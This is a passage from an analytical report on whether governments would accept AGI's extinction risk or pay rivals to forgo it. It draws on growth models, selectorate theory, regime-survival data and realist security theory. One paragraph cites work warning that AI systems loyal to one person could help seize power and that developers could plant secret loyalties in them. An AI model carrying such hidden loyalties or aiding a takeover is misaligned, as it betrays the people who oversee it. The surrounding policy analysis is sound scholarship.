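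Paying a rival not to build AGI is another way to reduce the same risk, so these sums are a guide to what the paying side might afford. The cheapest deals priced earlier were for a rival with a 10% chance of a thousandfold rise in income, and they cost 5% to 11% of that rival's national income. Several rich countries could together raise this if they believed the deal removed a 1% risk of extinction. But each country would be safer if the deal went ahead, whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

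In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) is more cautious about the gains. Production depends on chains of tasks, and growth cannot speed up much until machines can do nearly all of them. These "weak links" delay the benefits but may bring the dangers forward, because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's article. In the first model, 3% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk give a ratio of growth to risk of 3, half of what the planner needs to start.

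Neither version of the A.I. dilemma lets the planner wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until research has made AI safer. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a related finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. This strengthens the case for a temporary halt.

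### Dividing a thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, starts from the same diminishing returns but asks how rivals would divide AI's wealth. He argues that if AI multiplied the world's resources by a thousand, the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% would look small, and rivals would have much less reason to fight. He made this argument in a 2018 talk and a 2024 essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", the economic term for a change that benefits at least one party and harms nobody.

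Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources and have logarithmic utility. The table compares a modest expansion with an enormous one.

| Change in utility from today | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an equal share | +0.41 | +6.91 |
| Taking 90% | +0.99 | +7.50 |
| Being left with 10% | −1.20 | +5.30 |

Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 to a party's utility in both columns, because differences in logarithmic utility depend only on proportions. That more than doubles the party's gain in the modest expansion but adds less than a tenth to it in the enormous one, where the loser also ends up far richer than before.

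Whether this should discourage a rational state depends on what happens if its attempt to take 90% fails. If the conflict destroys the whole expansion and leaves the state where it started, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 41% in the modest case and 92% in the enormous one. If failure only means ending up with 10%, the threshold is 73% in both cases, so the thousandfold expansion makes no difference. Drexler's argument therefore depends on conflict destroying wealth as well as dividing it unequally. He does say that "greed brings risk", and the essay mentions global destruction as a possible consequence.

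In a footnote to the essay, Drexler concedes that under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same utility. But he argues that most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling their income to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which it is judged, and that his argument works because leaders would be making one decision about the whole expansion from today's position.

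A higher γ explains this plausible intuition just as well. At γ = 2, the second doubling is worth a thousandth of the first from any position. If a failed grab would destroy the expansion, an attempt would need a 99.96% chance of success to be worthwhile. If Drexler is right that the starting position matters, the agreement is less stable, because leaders who were already a thousand times richer would judge from their new position and might want the other 40%. They would need to bind themselves before the expansion began.

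The argument also supports sharing AGI more than forgoing it. Under logarithmic utility, a state would need to be paid about 31 times its present income to give up an even chance of a thousandfold rise in income. No one could pay that out of today's economy, so states could not be compensated this way if they all gave up AGI. But a partner that started at the same size and grew a thousandfold could pay it with about 3% of its income.

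Drexler is less confident about power than about wealth. In the essay, Drexler accepts that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic", but hopes that people would care less about their relative wealth if everyone gained hugely. The essay also asserts that countries can be safe from each other even when their resources are very unequal, but leaves the proof to further work. In the talk, Drexler suggests building weapons and other systems that can only defend, so that neither side's preparations frighten the other. A state that doubted it could be kept safe would still see a rival's 90% share as a threat, even if its own 10% made it rich.

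### Planners and governments

These results describe what a benevolent planner would do. Jones says they are not predictions or prescriptions, according to Stanford GSB Insights. An actual government differs from that planner in several ways, but caring only about its own citizens is not enough to change the answer. Population cancels out of Jones's first model, so a selfish country would choose the same risk as the whole world if everyone shared equally in the growth and the danger.

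If one country gets all the growth from AI while everyone shares the danger, it can gain, by its own reckoning, from a risk that leaves the world as a whole worse off. Suppose that all countries are equally rich and that one with a quarter of the world's people gets 10% growth while the others get none. A planner for that country would start the AI at any yearly risk of extinction below 1.7%, but a planner for the whole world would do so only below 0.4%.

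The people who decide may also be less cautious than the public. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it would put such leaders near the γ of 1 or less at which the planner accepts enormous risks. A short time horizon also makes a leader more willing to accept the risk. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 5% discount rate, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 30 years later, which is longer than most leaders expect to be in office.

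Some parts of government do reason like Jones's planner. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on it instead of appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future, because that appeal would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. But a decision about AGI would probably go to a national security council, which does not usually put a dollar value on its own citizens' lives.

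The models' main outcomes are prosperity and extinction, so they also leave out much of what a national security council worries about, such as a coup, a lost province or humiliating dependence on another country. In Jones's model, refusing AI leads to a safe world with 2% annual growth. A government can choose that world only if its rivals refuse AI too, and Jones's slides list competition between AI developers as an open question.

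## Whether wealth keeps adding to regime survival and domestic prosperity

A ruler who cares only about staying in office has bounded utility, because the probability of survival can't exceed 1. If the ruler already has a 90% chance of being in office in ten years, no amount of wealth can add more than ten percentage points. An AGI gamble with a 50% chance of removing the ruler offers at most a 50% chance of survival, so such a ruler should refuse it however large the prize.

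Rulers presumably also care how long they stay in power. If they lose power with a constant probability h each year and discount the future at a rate r, their time in office is worth about 1/(r + h) years. Even if nobody can remove them, this value cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 years at a discount rate of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. The lower rate might suit a party or dynasty that plans centuries ahead. Leaving foreign conquest aside, the value of wealth to such rulers depends on how far it lowers h.

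### What rulers do with money

Selectorate theory is an influential account of why rulers need money. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. In an autocracy it may be a few generals or party officials. The leader spends revenue on public goods, which benefit everyone, and on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the coalition.

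Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give everyone a benefit worth $20. A leader with ten essential supporters can pay them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. With 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good.

Supporters who defect risk losing their privileges, because a challenger who wins may not need them afterwards. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the next coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a leader needs 100 supporters and could draw them from 10,000 people, a defector has a 1% chance of keeping the privileges. When the chance is this low, the leader can pay supporters less to stay loyal and keep more of the revenue.

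Extra revenue does not necessarily make the leader safer, because a successful challenger would control the same revenue and can promise more of it. But it can leave a larger surplus. In the model, a leader who stays in office gets a fixed benefit plus whatever is left after paying for both kinds of goods. The model assumes, for simplicity and not as a finding about real rulers, that each extra dollar of surplus is worth as much as the last. Still, it shows that a limit on the value of survival need not limit the value of wealth to a ruler, who may want more money for projects such as palaces or a colony on Mars.

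The theory also suggests that the form of a payment matters. Cash suits a ruler with a small coalition, who can distribute it to the members. A shared medical technology would do more for an elected leader who needs millions of votes. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical tests behind selectorate theory leave out variables that bias the results, so the theory's logic is more reliable than its statistical findings.

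### Income and the risk of losing power

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty made coups much more likely. In their sample, coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest, and one coup raised the chance of another. They conclude that even authoritarian governments have a strong incentive to promote growth. This is hard to reconcile with selectorate theory. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), by Bueno de Mesquita's team, argues that for autocrats "bad policy is often good politics", because money spent on development is not available for bribes.

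The Globalist cites a classic study in which each doubling of income per person cut the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. If each doubling halves the risk, the benefit of further doublings shrinks quickly. Take a ruler in a poor country who faces a 4% yearly risk of a coup and no other threat, and who discounts the future at 1%. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of immediately losing power that the ruler would accept for limitless wealth, which in this example would end the risk of coups.

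| National income per person | Yearly coup risk | Value of time in office | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20 years | 80% |
| 4 | 1% | 50 years | 50% |
| 16 | 0.25% | 80 years | 20% |
| 64 | 0.06% | 94 years | 6% |

A 64-fold gap in income is realistic. In the data used in *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), the United States in 1989 was 80 times as rich as Burma in 1950. The paper follows 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that got most of their income from oil, and classifies every regime as a democracy or a dictatorship. The next table shows how often each kind gave way to the other. Incomes are per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

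| Income per person | Democracies ending each year | Dictatorships ending each year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Above $7,000 | 0% | 3.3% |

No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, even though thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above it. This is strong evidence that the risk is low, but not that it is zero. If the true rate of breakdown were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns in those 736 years.

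Dictatorships, by contrast, were safest when very poor, became more fragile as incomes rose, and may have become safer again above $6,000. The figure for the richest dictatorships is based on a single transition in 30 years of observations, so it could easily be luck. Przeworski and Limongi also count a series of dictators as one dictatorship, so their table is weak evidence of how long any one dictator lasted. An autocrat could not conclude from it that a richer country would be safer to rule.

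Przeworski and Limongi suggest that diminishing marginal utility explains why rich democracies survive. A faction can accept its share of national income under democracy or fight for all of it, and winning everything matters less when its share is already comfortable. Like Drexler's argument about dividing AI's wealth, this explanation works only if γ is above 1 or the expected loss from fighting grows with income. The risk of death would be such a loss, since richer people have more to lose. Przeworski and Limongi add that a poor country replaces capital destroyed in a fight faster than a rich one does.

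### Whether income is the cause

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, doubt that wealth makes countries democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' histories may explain both differences. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used country fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between countries, to test whether a country becomes more democratic as it becomes richer.

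Their main sample covers 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, with democracy scored from 0 to 1. Without fixed effects, the coefficient on the logarithm of income is 0.072, so a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of less than 0.007 in the score five years later. With fixed effects, the coefficient falls to 0.010 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also report that a follow-up paper found no effect of income on transitions to or from democracy. Their preferred explanation is that countries took different political and economic paths at critical moments over the past 500 years.

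For a government considering AGI, studying how a country changes as its income changes is more relevant than comparing rich and poor countries, because AGI would change the country's income but not its history. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, becoming richer would not in itself make a political system safer.

Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel (2011) reply in *Reestablishing the Income-Democracy Nexus* that the data had too little variation for the method to detect an effect. Almost a fifth of the observations in one main index already have the top score for democracy, so those countries cannot score higher however rich they become. Using newer income data and a statistical method that allows for this limit, they find that income still has a positive effect on democracy when fixed effects are included. The political scientist Carles Boix likewise argues in *Democracy, Development and the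 International System* that development encourages transitions to democracy and stabilises democracies.

Other researchers think the effect depends on how rich a country is, but they disagree about how. Moral-Benito and Bartolucci (2012) find in *Income and democracy* that income increases democracy only in poor countries. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (2025) reports nearly the reverse, that economic expansions improve political rights in more developed countries, while contractions improve them in less developed ones. If so, an autocrat in a fairly rich country would have reason to fear further growth, though an elected government might welcome its effect on political rights.

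Whichever side of this dispute is right, a thousandfold increase in income would add little to the safety of a rich country's democracy, because income has either already provided most of the protection it can or was never the source of that protection.

### Richer democracies since 1990

Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* reports that Przeworski and Limongi's income threshold held for 25 years after their data ended, and treats Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as the first exception. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, also treats Turkey as an outlier. It concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry rather than oil or minerals.

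But democracies can weaken without collapsing. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) identifies 23 periods between 1995 and 2020 in which elected leaders escaped the control of voters, courts and legislatures. Inequality strongly predicted these periods. In the simplest model, a country's yearly chance of being in one is 4% at Sweden's level of inequality, 8.4% at that of the United States and 31% at South Africa's. National income had no apparent effect when the model controlled only for inequality, and a borderline protective effect when it also controlled for the year.

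This is a correlation, though it held in more than 100 versions of the analysis. It suggests that the distribution of AGI's wealth could matter more to a democracy than the total. If AGI made a country a thousand times richer but most of the gain went to the owners of a few companies, the constitution might be in more danger than before. The country's leader might accept this danger, because democratic erosion usually strengthens whoever is in office.

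### Growth and expectations

Rising income may protect a government more than high income does. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, democracies broke down at a rate of 5.2% a year after incomes fell and 1.6% after they grew, and only the previous year's growth mattered. Below $2,000 per person, 12 democracies fell after a total of 107 country-years of decline. But above the Argentine level, no democracy fell in 252 country-years of economic crisis, so a high enough income seems to have protected democracies even from recessions.

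Wealth may not protect autocrats from coups. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* models autocracies in which people cannot observe a ruler's policies directly, so they judge the ruler by how the economy has done lately. In the paper's data, a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47%, while the level of income has only a weak effect.

If growth keeps a ruler in office, a fixed yearly payment helps the ruler less than its size suggests. The payment of 11% of national income calculated earlier, if phased in evenly over ten years, would add about one percentage point to yearly growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. A thousandfold rise in income could mean decades of rapid growth, which is longer than most leaders hold office. The political benefit of growth therefore need not level off during one leader's career, even if it fades for later governments.

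Citizens' satisfaction raises a similar problem. Layard and colleagues' happiness surveys gave a γ slightly above 1, but richer people may be happier than poorer ones even if a country does not become happier as it grows. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness in the United States had shown no clear rise between 1946 and 1970.

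Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed Easterlin's conclusion in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Using data from many more countries, they found that average life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of national income, with no income at which the gains stop, and that growth generally brings greater satisfaction. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020) that such results mix short-run recoveries from recessions with long-run trends. Over long periods, they found no significant relation between a country's growth and its change in happiness, which they attributed mainly to people comparing themselves with others whose incomes are also rising.

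China's experience suggests that economic growth does not always make people more satisfied with their lives. In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), Easterlin and three colleagues found that satisfaction fell for over a decade and was no higher in 2010 than in 1990, although consumption per person had risen at least fourfold. They link the fall to unemployment and the loss of the old social safety net. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout, so dissatisfaction does not necessarily endanger a regime.

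More recent evidence about individuals shows no point at which more money stops adding to happiness. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) found that very wealthy people were substantially happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. But the very wealthy are also richer than nearly everyone around them, so this result cannot separate the benefit of having money from the benefit of having more than others. If everyone in a country became a thousand times richer, they would get only the benefit of having money.

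Even Stevenson and Wolfers's logarithmic pattern cannot continue forever on a survey scale that stops at 10. If a country scores 7 and each doubling of income adds half a point, it reaches the top after six doublings, when it is 64 times as rich. We cannot tell from the surveys whether people would go on benefiting after that or would raise their standards and report a 7 again.

If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, a negotiated payment that raises income should keep citizens more satisfied. If Easterlin is right, citizens who received a fixed payment while their neighbours grew rich on safe AI could become less satisfied even as their own incomes rose, so the partners would have to link the payment to their own growth or agree to forgo the same technology.

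### What AGI could do to a ruler's hold on power

AGI could change a ruler's chances of survival even if it added nothing to national income. If machines replaced workers quickly, an elected government might face millions of angry voters even as the economy grew. An autocrat might have less to fear from the same people. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ask when a leader threatened by revolution will give citizens more public goods and when he or she will instead suppress freedom of assembly and information. Their answer depends partly on the source of government revenue. A government that relies on its citizens' work loses revenue when it represses them, but one that relies on oil loses little. An economy run by machines could put any government in the same position as an oil state, and a general strike would no longer threaten it.

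AI already helps with repression. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. More capable systems could also shrink the winning coalition by replacing the police, officials and soldiers whose loyalty a ruler now has to buy. In the earlier example, cutting essential supporters from 100 to 10 would let the leader pay each ten times as much, or keep most of the money.

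The same technology could help a rival overthrow the president or party secretary who sponsors an AGI project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state could use AI systems loyal to one person to seize absolute power. It also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the government believes it controls.

Uncertainty of this kind appeals most to rulers who are already insecure. The ruler in the earlier example, with a 5% yearly risk of losing power and a 1% discount rate, has a time in office worth 17 years. If AGI is equally likely to cut that risk to 1% or raise it to 10%, the value rises to about 30 years, even though the average risk goes up, because the gain from a long, safe reign outweighs the loss from an even shorter one. For a ruler whose risk is only 1%, an equal chance of a 0.2% or a 10%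 risk lowers the value from 50 years to 46. A leader who expects to lose office soon has still less reason to be careful.

Very patient rulers are harder to satisfy, even when they are secure. If a ruling party discounts the future at 0.1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of losing power, its expected time in office is worth 91 years after discounting. Permanent control would be worth 1,000, so the party's utility is bounded but still far below its maximum. The party would accept up to a 91% chance of immediate ruin to get permanent control.

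Extra income would do little to help a rich democracy survive, and its effect on an autocracy is uncertain. Continued growth and tighter control could still be worth a great deal to the people in charge. Other states can pay for some growth, but few would want to supply tools of repression. A general halt would give an insecure ruler some protection, because it would also keep AGI away from the generals and company heads who might use it to take over.

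## Whether states can have enough security

A ruler with no rivals at home may still fear foreign armies. How much AGI could offer such a ruler depends partly on whether extra safety becomes less valuable as a country gets more of it.

*The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) defines security as a low probability of damage to what a state already values. This adapts a definition from *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (Wolfers, 1952), which described security as the absence of threats. Baldwin prefers to refer to damage because a country can protect itself without removing the threat. Building codes, for example, make buildings less likely to collapse in an earthquake without making earthquakes less likely.

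Security is a matter of probability, so it comes in degrees. The American general Jacob Devers disagreed: "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." Baldwin replies that no country can be completely secure, so every government has to decide how much security is enough.

### What more security is worth

What Baldwin calls the prime value approach judges security by what life would be like without it. Thomas Hobbes thought such a life would be "nasty, brutish, and short", so people need security before they can enjoy anything else. Baldwin points out that the same argument works for air, water and food. A state that put security first would spend everything on it, since it could always be a little safer, but even prehistoric people gave up some safety when they left their caves to look for food.

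The core value approach treats security as one of several goals that outrank all others. A state could buy both food and weapons but would have no reason to spend anything on museums. Baldwin prefers to consider marginal value, or how much a little more security is worth to a state that already has some. A glass of water is worth more to someone stranded in a desert than to someone drowning in a lake. A rational government would keep spending on security until the next dollar did more good elsewhere.

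The marginal value approach is the only one a government can use to decide how to divide a budget. It also fits what governments do, since even countries at war spend money on things other than security. But Baldwin assumes that each addition to security is worth less than the last, and the examples do not prove this. People may leave a cave to look for food because they are getting hungrier, even if they value safety as much as ever.

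Wolfers gives some historical support, noting that legislatures often refuse to pay for weapons even when nobody doubts they would make the country safer. He also knew of no country that had started a preventive war purely for security, with the possible exception of Hitler's Germany. However, many historians think that fear of Russia's growing strength helped push Germany into war in 1914. Wolfers suggests that nations find defence a burden and keep it at the lowest level they consider adequate. Beyond some point, the gain in security "no longer compensates for the added costs of attaining it". His point that further spending buys less and less safety differs from Baldwin's claim that safety itself becomes less valuable.

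Wolfers also explains why a state might never feel safe enough. It may acquire bases and buffer zones to protect what it already has, and then need to protect those as well. The logical end of this process is world domination, and even a world ruler would have to fear revolt. A country that grew rich from AGI would likewise have more to protect. Wolfers guesses that the most anxious countries are those that have recently been attacked or have suddenly lost the safety they had long enjoyed. The United States might well become anxious for the second reason if a rival built AGI first.

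### How much wealth for how much safety

Realists hold that states compete for security and power because no higher authority protects them. They disagree about how much wealth a state will give up to become safer. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks 1997) divides realists by whether they think states respond to the possibility or the probability of an attack.

Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school, argues that states must always be ready for war because it could break out at any time. In Brooks's reading, Waltz's states assume the worst because defeat could be catastrophic, a friendly neighbour can turn hostile, and only a country's own defences are reliable. Such a state would give up almost any amount of wealth to remove even a small military danger. Waltz accepts that governments sometimes choose differently, but expects them to suffer for it.

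Brooks compares this attitude to the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. A government that followed this rule would ignore the size of AGI's possible benefits. If pursuing AGI could end in extinction and refusing it could at worst end in conquest, the government would refuse. But if a rival's AI could also cause extinction, both options have the same worst result, and the government could not use the rule to choose between them. A treaty to stop everyone would not change this, because a state could always violate it secretly.

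Baldwin objects that Waltz never specifies how much assurance of survival is enough. Waltz compares a state seeking security to a firm seeking profit, but profit is what remains after costs, so a firm always wants more of it. A state must still subtract the costs of security, so it can sensibly turn down more security when it would have to give up too much to get it. This is a serious weakness in a theory modelled on economics. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, also criticises neorealism on economic grounds, and notes that neorealists base their claim to be scientific partly on parallels with economics.

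Brooks uses the name "postclassical realism" for the view that states weigh the probability of an attack and accept some danger in return for a large enough economic gain. Suppose that conquest would be as bad for a state as losing ten years' national income. Each percentage point of yearly risk is then as bad as losing a tenth of a year's income, and the state would accept one more point in return for any gain larger than that. A negotiator could therefore offer such a state economic gains in return for accepting more risk. Brooks thought that German and Japanese defence policy in the early 1990s fitted this view better than it fitted Waltz's.

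A postclassical state may be harder to satisfy in another way. Brooks argues that it ultimately wants power, meaning control over economic resources, because it can use those resources for almost any purpose. It will therefore accept slightly less safety in exchange for more wealth, but may never have enough wealth. Waltz's state puts safety before wealth and is also impatient. When it neglects its economy to arm today, it gives up later safety for present safety, because wealth pays for future armies. Such a state would care little about yearly payments spread over decades, but might care a great deal about a guarantee that took effect at once.

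John Mearsheimer's offensive realism leaves states the least room to be satisfied with their security, because it holds that no state can be truly secure while others have significant power. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, contrasts this with defensive realism, which holds that all states can sometimes be safe at once, for instance when technology makes defence easier than attack. The review adds that in Mearsheimer's theory, any state that gets the chance will bid for hegemony, a position in which no other state could threaten it. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* explains that states do so in this theory because they cannot know how large a lead would keep them safe or predict what their rivals will be capable of in ten or twenty years.

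Mearsheimer believes that oceans make world domination practically impossible, so a great power can at most hope to dominate its own region. AGI that gave one state a decisive strategic advantage would remove this limit, and states that behave as Mearsheimer describes would strongly want such AGI.

But they would want it for safety, so their possible gain has a ceiling, like that of a ruler who cares only about staying in office. Suppose a state cares only about staying independent for the next fifty years, and AGI has a 50% chance of making it unchallengeable. If the state otherwise has a 30% chance of losing its independence, it would accept up to a 21% chance that AGI destroyed it. If it otherwise has only a 5% chance, it would accept up to a 2.6% chance of destruction. Offensive and defensive realists would disagree about which figure describes the world, and about whether anything short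 of hegemony makes a state safer. Under either theory, AGI is worth less to a state that is already safe.

Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that value arms only as a means to other ends. The states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack each other. Powell proves that under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which neither attacks.

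In a model of this kind, diminishing returns to consumption can help keep the peace. Suppose two equally rich countries each spend 10% of their income on arms. If they fight, the winner takes nine-tenths of the loser's income and never needs arms again. A country that cared only about its expected income would attack if its chance of winning were above 44%. A country with diminishing returns (γ = 2) would attack only if its chance were above 94%. Fewer arms are enough to deter the second country, so its neighbour can spend more on other things. But even that country would be tempted to attack if AGI made victory nearly certain.

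### Safe states with other aims

A state that has enough security may want something else. Wolfers mentions rulers who seek conquest and glory whatever the consequences, and idealists who would go to war to free other peoples. Both accept more danger to gain something they don't have.

Palmer and Morgan's "two-good" theory, set out in *A Theory of Foreign Policy* (2006), assumes that every state wants both maintenance, which means protecting the features of the world it likes, and change, which means altering those it dislikes. Because resources are limited, each state has to choose a mixture of the two. The theory also assumes that keeping things as they are is easier than changing them. A weak state will therefore do best to concentrate on maintenance, while a state that grows stronger will put more of its new resources into change.

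Alliances can have a similar effect. Palmer and Morgan argue that American protection freed Britain and France to pursue other aims, and that they could not have invaded Egypt in 1956 without it. A border guarantee offered in return for giving up AGI might likewise free the recipient to cause trouble elsewhere. AGI would probably make a country more ambitious too, by making it stronger.

In an earlier version of the theory, a state's utility is Q₁ᵃ × Q₂ᵇ, where Q₁ is maintenance, Q₂ is change, and both exponents are positive. If both exponents are one half, a state with 1 unit of maintenance gains 1 unit of utility when change rises from 4 to 9. A state with 4 units of maintenance gains 2 from the same rise. Each extra unit of maintenance adds less utility than the one before, as Baldwin would expect, but it also makes change more valuable. A very safe state with this utility function would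 still want AGI if AGI helped it reshape the world.

### When "diminishing returns" has no meaning

The arguments so far depend on security having units in which it can be measured. O'Neill (1998) argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that most goals in international politics have no such units, so many claims about states' attitudes to risk are meaningless.

Concavity compares equal additions to a good, so it makes sense only if someone can identify equal additions. Adding a dollar is the same operation whether a person starts with $2 or $5, so economists say that money has an interval scale. IQ scores do not have one, because nobody can say in what sense a rise from 60 to 70 equals a rise from 130 to 140. The decision to sign a treaty or intervene in a war usually involves a mixture of goals, and nobody can measure equal amounts of that mixture.

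In Bueno de Mesquita's early theory of war, whether a leader counts as risk-averse can depend on how the outcomes are divided. The theory places losing a war, staying at peace and winning a war at equal distances along a line. Suppose a leader scores these outcomes at 0, 60 and 100. Peace scores above the midpoint of 50, so the leader counts as risk-averse. O'Neill then splits defeat into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively, which makes losing indecisively the middle of five equally spaced outcomes. If the leader scores losing badly at 0 and losing indecisively at 20, the same test classifies the same leader as risk-seeking.

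Even a goal that can be measured well can have more than one good scale. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an interest rate i and whose utility is i^(3/2). This curve gets steeper as the rate rises, so the investor is risk-seeking about interest rates. But above about 5.9%, the same utility is concave when plotted against the final sum of money, so the investor is risk-averse about money.

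For example, suppose the investor has an even chance of earning 10% or 20% a year. The final sum will be about $25,900 or $61,900.

| Sure alternative | Final sum | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The average interest rate, 15% | $40,500 | The gamble |
| The average final sum | $43,900 | The sure sum |

The investor is consistent because the gamble's certainty equivalent, about $41,900, lies between the two sure sums. Only the label "risk-seeking" or "risk-averse" changes, depending on which average is used for comparison.

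This limits the objection. National income is naturally measured in money, so the earlier calculations with γ still make sense. A state can also have a compensation price whatever its attitude to risk, just as the investor has a certainty equivalent. And if utility has a ceiling of 100, that ceiling stays the same whether an analyst measures security in missiles, square kilometres or years of peace. But the objection does mean that an analyst cannot simply assume security has diminishing returns and conclude that a state would give up its chance of AGI for little compensation.

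### O'Neill's substitute

O'Neill proposes another test of attitudes to risk, which works for goals that have no units. Someone who would like both a car and a boat must choose between two lotteries. One gives an even chance of both or neither. The other gives exactly one of them, with an even chance of each. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of the car and a 50% chance of the boat, so it does not matter which prize the person prefers. A risk-averse person chooses to be sure of getting something, while a risk-seeker tries for everything. In symbols, a person is risk-averse if

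u(car) + u(boat) > u(both) + u(neither).

Mathematicians call this property submodularity, which roughly means that each prize adds less when the person already has the other. The test requires only that both prizes are better than one, and that one is better than none.

Suppose a state must choose between an even chance of having both independence and wealth or neither, and a guarantee of exactly one, with each equally likely. If it scores independence alone at 70, wealth alone at 50, both at 100 and neither at 0, it is risk-averse and prefers the guarantee, because 70 plus 50 is more than 100 plus 0. If it scores wealth without independence at only 10, the first sum falls to 80 and the state is risk-seeking. Hobbes's argument that nothing is worth having without security therefore has an odd consequence. It implies that security makes every other good more valuable, so a state that accepts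 it would rather try for everything than be sure of one good.

O'Neill shows that Palmer and Morgan's earlier formula also makes every state risk-seeking. With exponents of one half, a state with 4 units of both goods has a utility of 4, and a state with 1 unit of each has a utility of 1. An even chance of either is worth 2.5, which is more than the utility of 2 that a state gets from 4 units of one good and 1 of the other. O'Neill rejects this result because people in experiments tend to be risk-averse about gains. He suggests another formula, 1 − e^(−aQ₁ − bQ₂), which makes states risk-averse and caps utility at 1. Whether a safe state loses interest in AGI therefore depends on which formula fits better, and neither is based on evidence about states' choices.

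Some evidence about individuals supports a ceiling. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for the combined utility of two good things, x and y:

u(x and y) = u(x) + u(y) − u(x)u(y)/C.

No combination of gains can be worth more than C. If C is 100 and each good is worth 60 alone, two of them are worth 84 and three are worth 93.6. O'Neill reports that experiments are consistent with the rule, though there was little research when he wrote and most of it used money. For losses, Luce's rule reverses the attitude to risk, so people who are losing tend to gamble. A government that saw a rival's lead in AI as a loss might therefore take a chance that it would refuse if it were ahead.

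### Survival as a measure of security

An obvious reply to O'Neill is that Baldwin's definition already supplies a scale. If security is a probability, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to 100%, and we can ask whether the second is worth less than the first.

A state that cares only about surviving cannot have enough security, because every percentage point of survival probability is worth the same to it. If survival is scored as 1 and destruction as 0, the average score of any gamble is the probability of survival. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) makes this point about leaders who care only about keeping office. These leaders are risk-neutral about their probability of staying in office, however cautious or reckless they look.

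In Goemans and Fey's model, two countries are in a dispute, and each leader needs the support of more than half of a group of influential citizens to stay in power. The better the outcome, the more likely each citizen is to support the leader. With 200 citizens, the leader's chance of staying in power rises slowly with better outcomes when the outcome is very bad or very good, and steeply in between.

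| Share of what is in dispute | Leader's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 35% | 2% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 45% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 76% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 65% | 98% |

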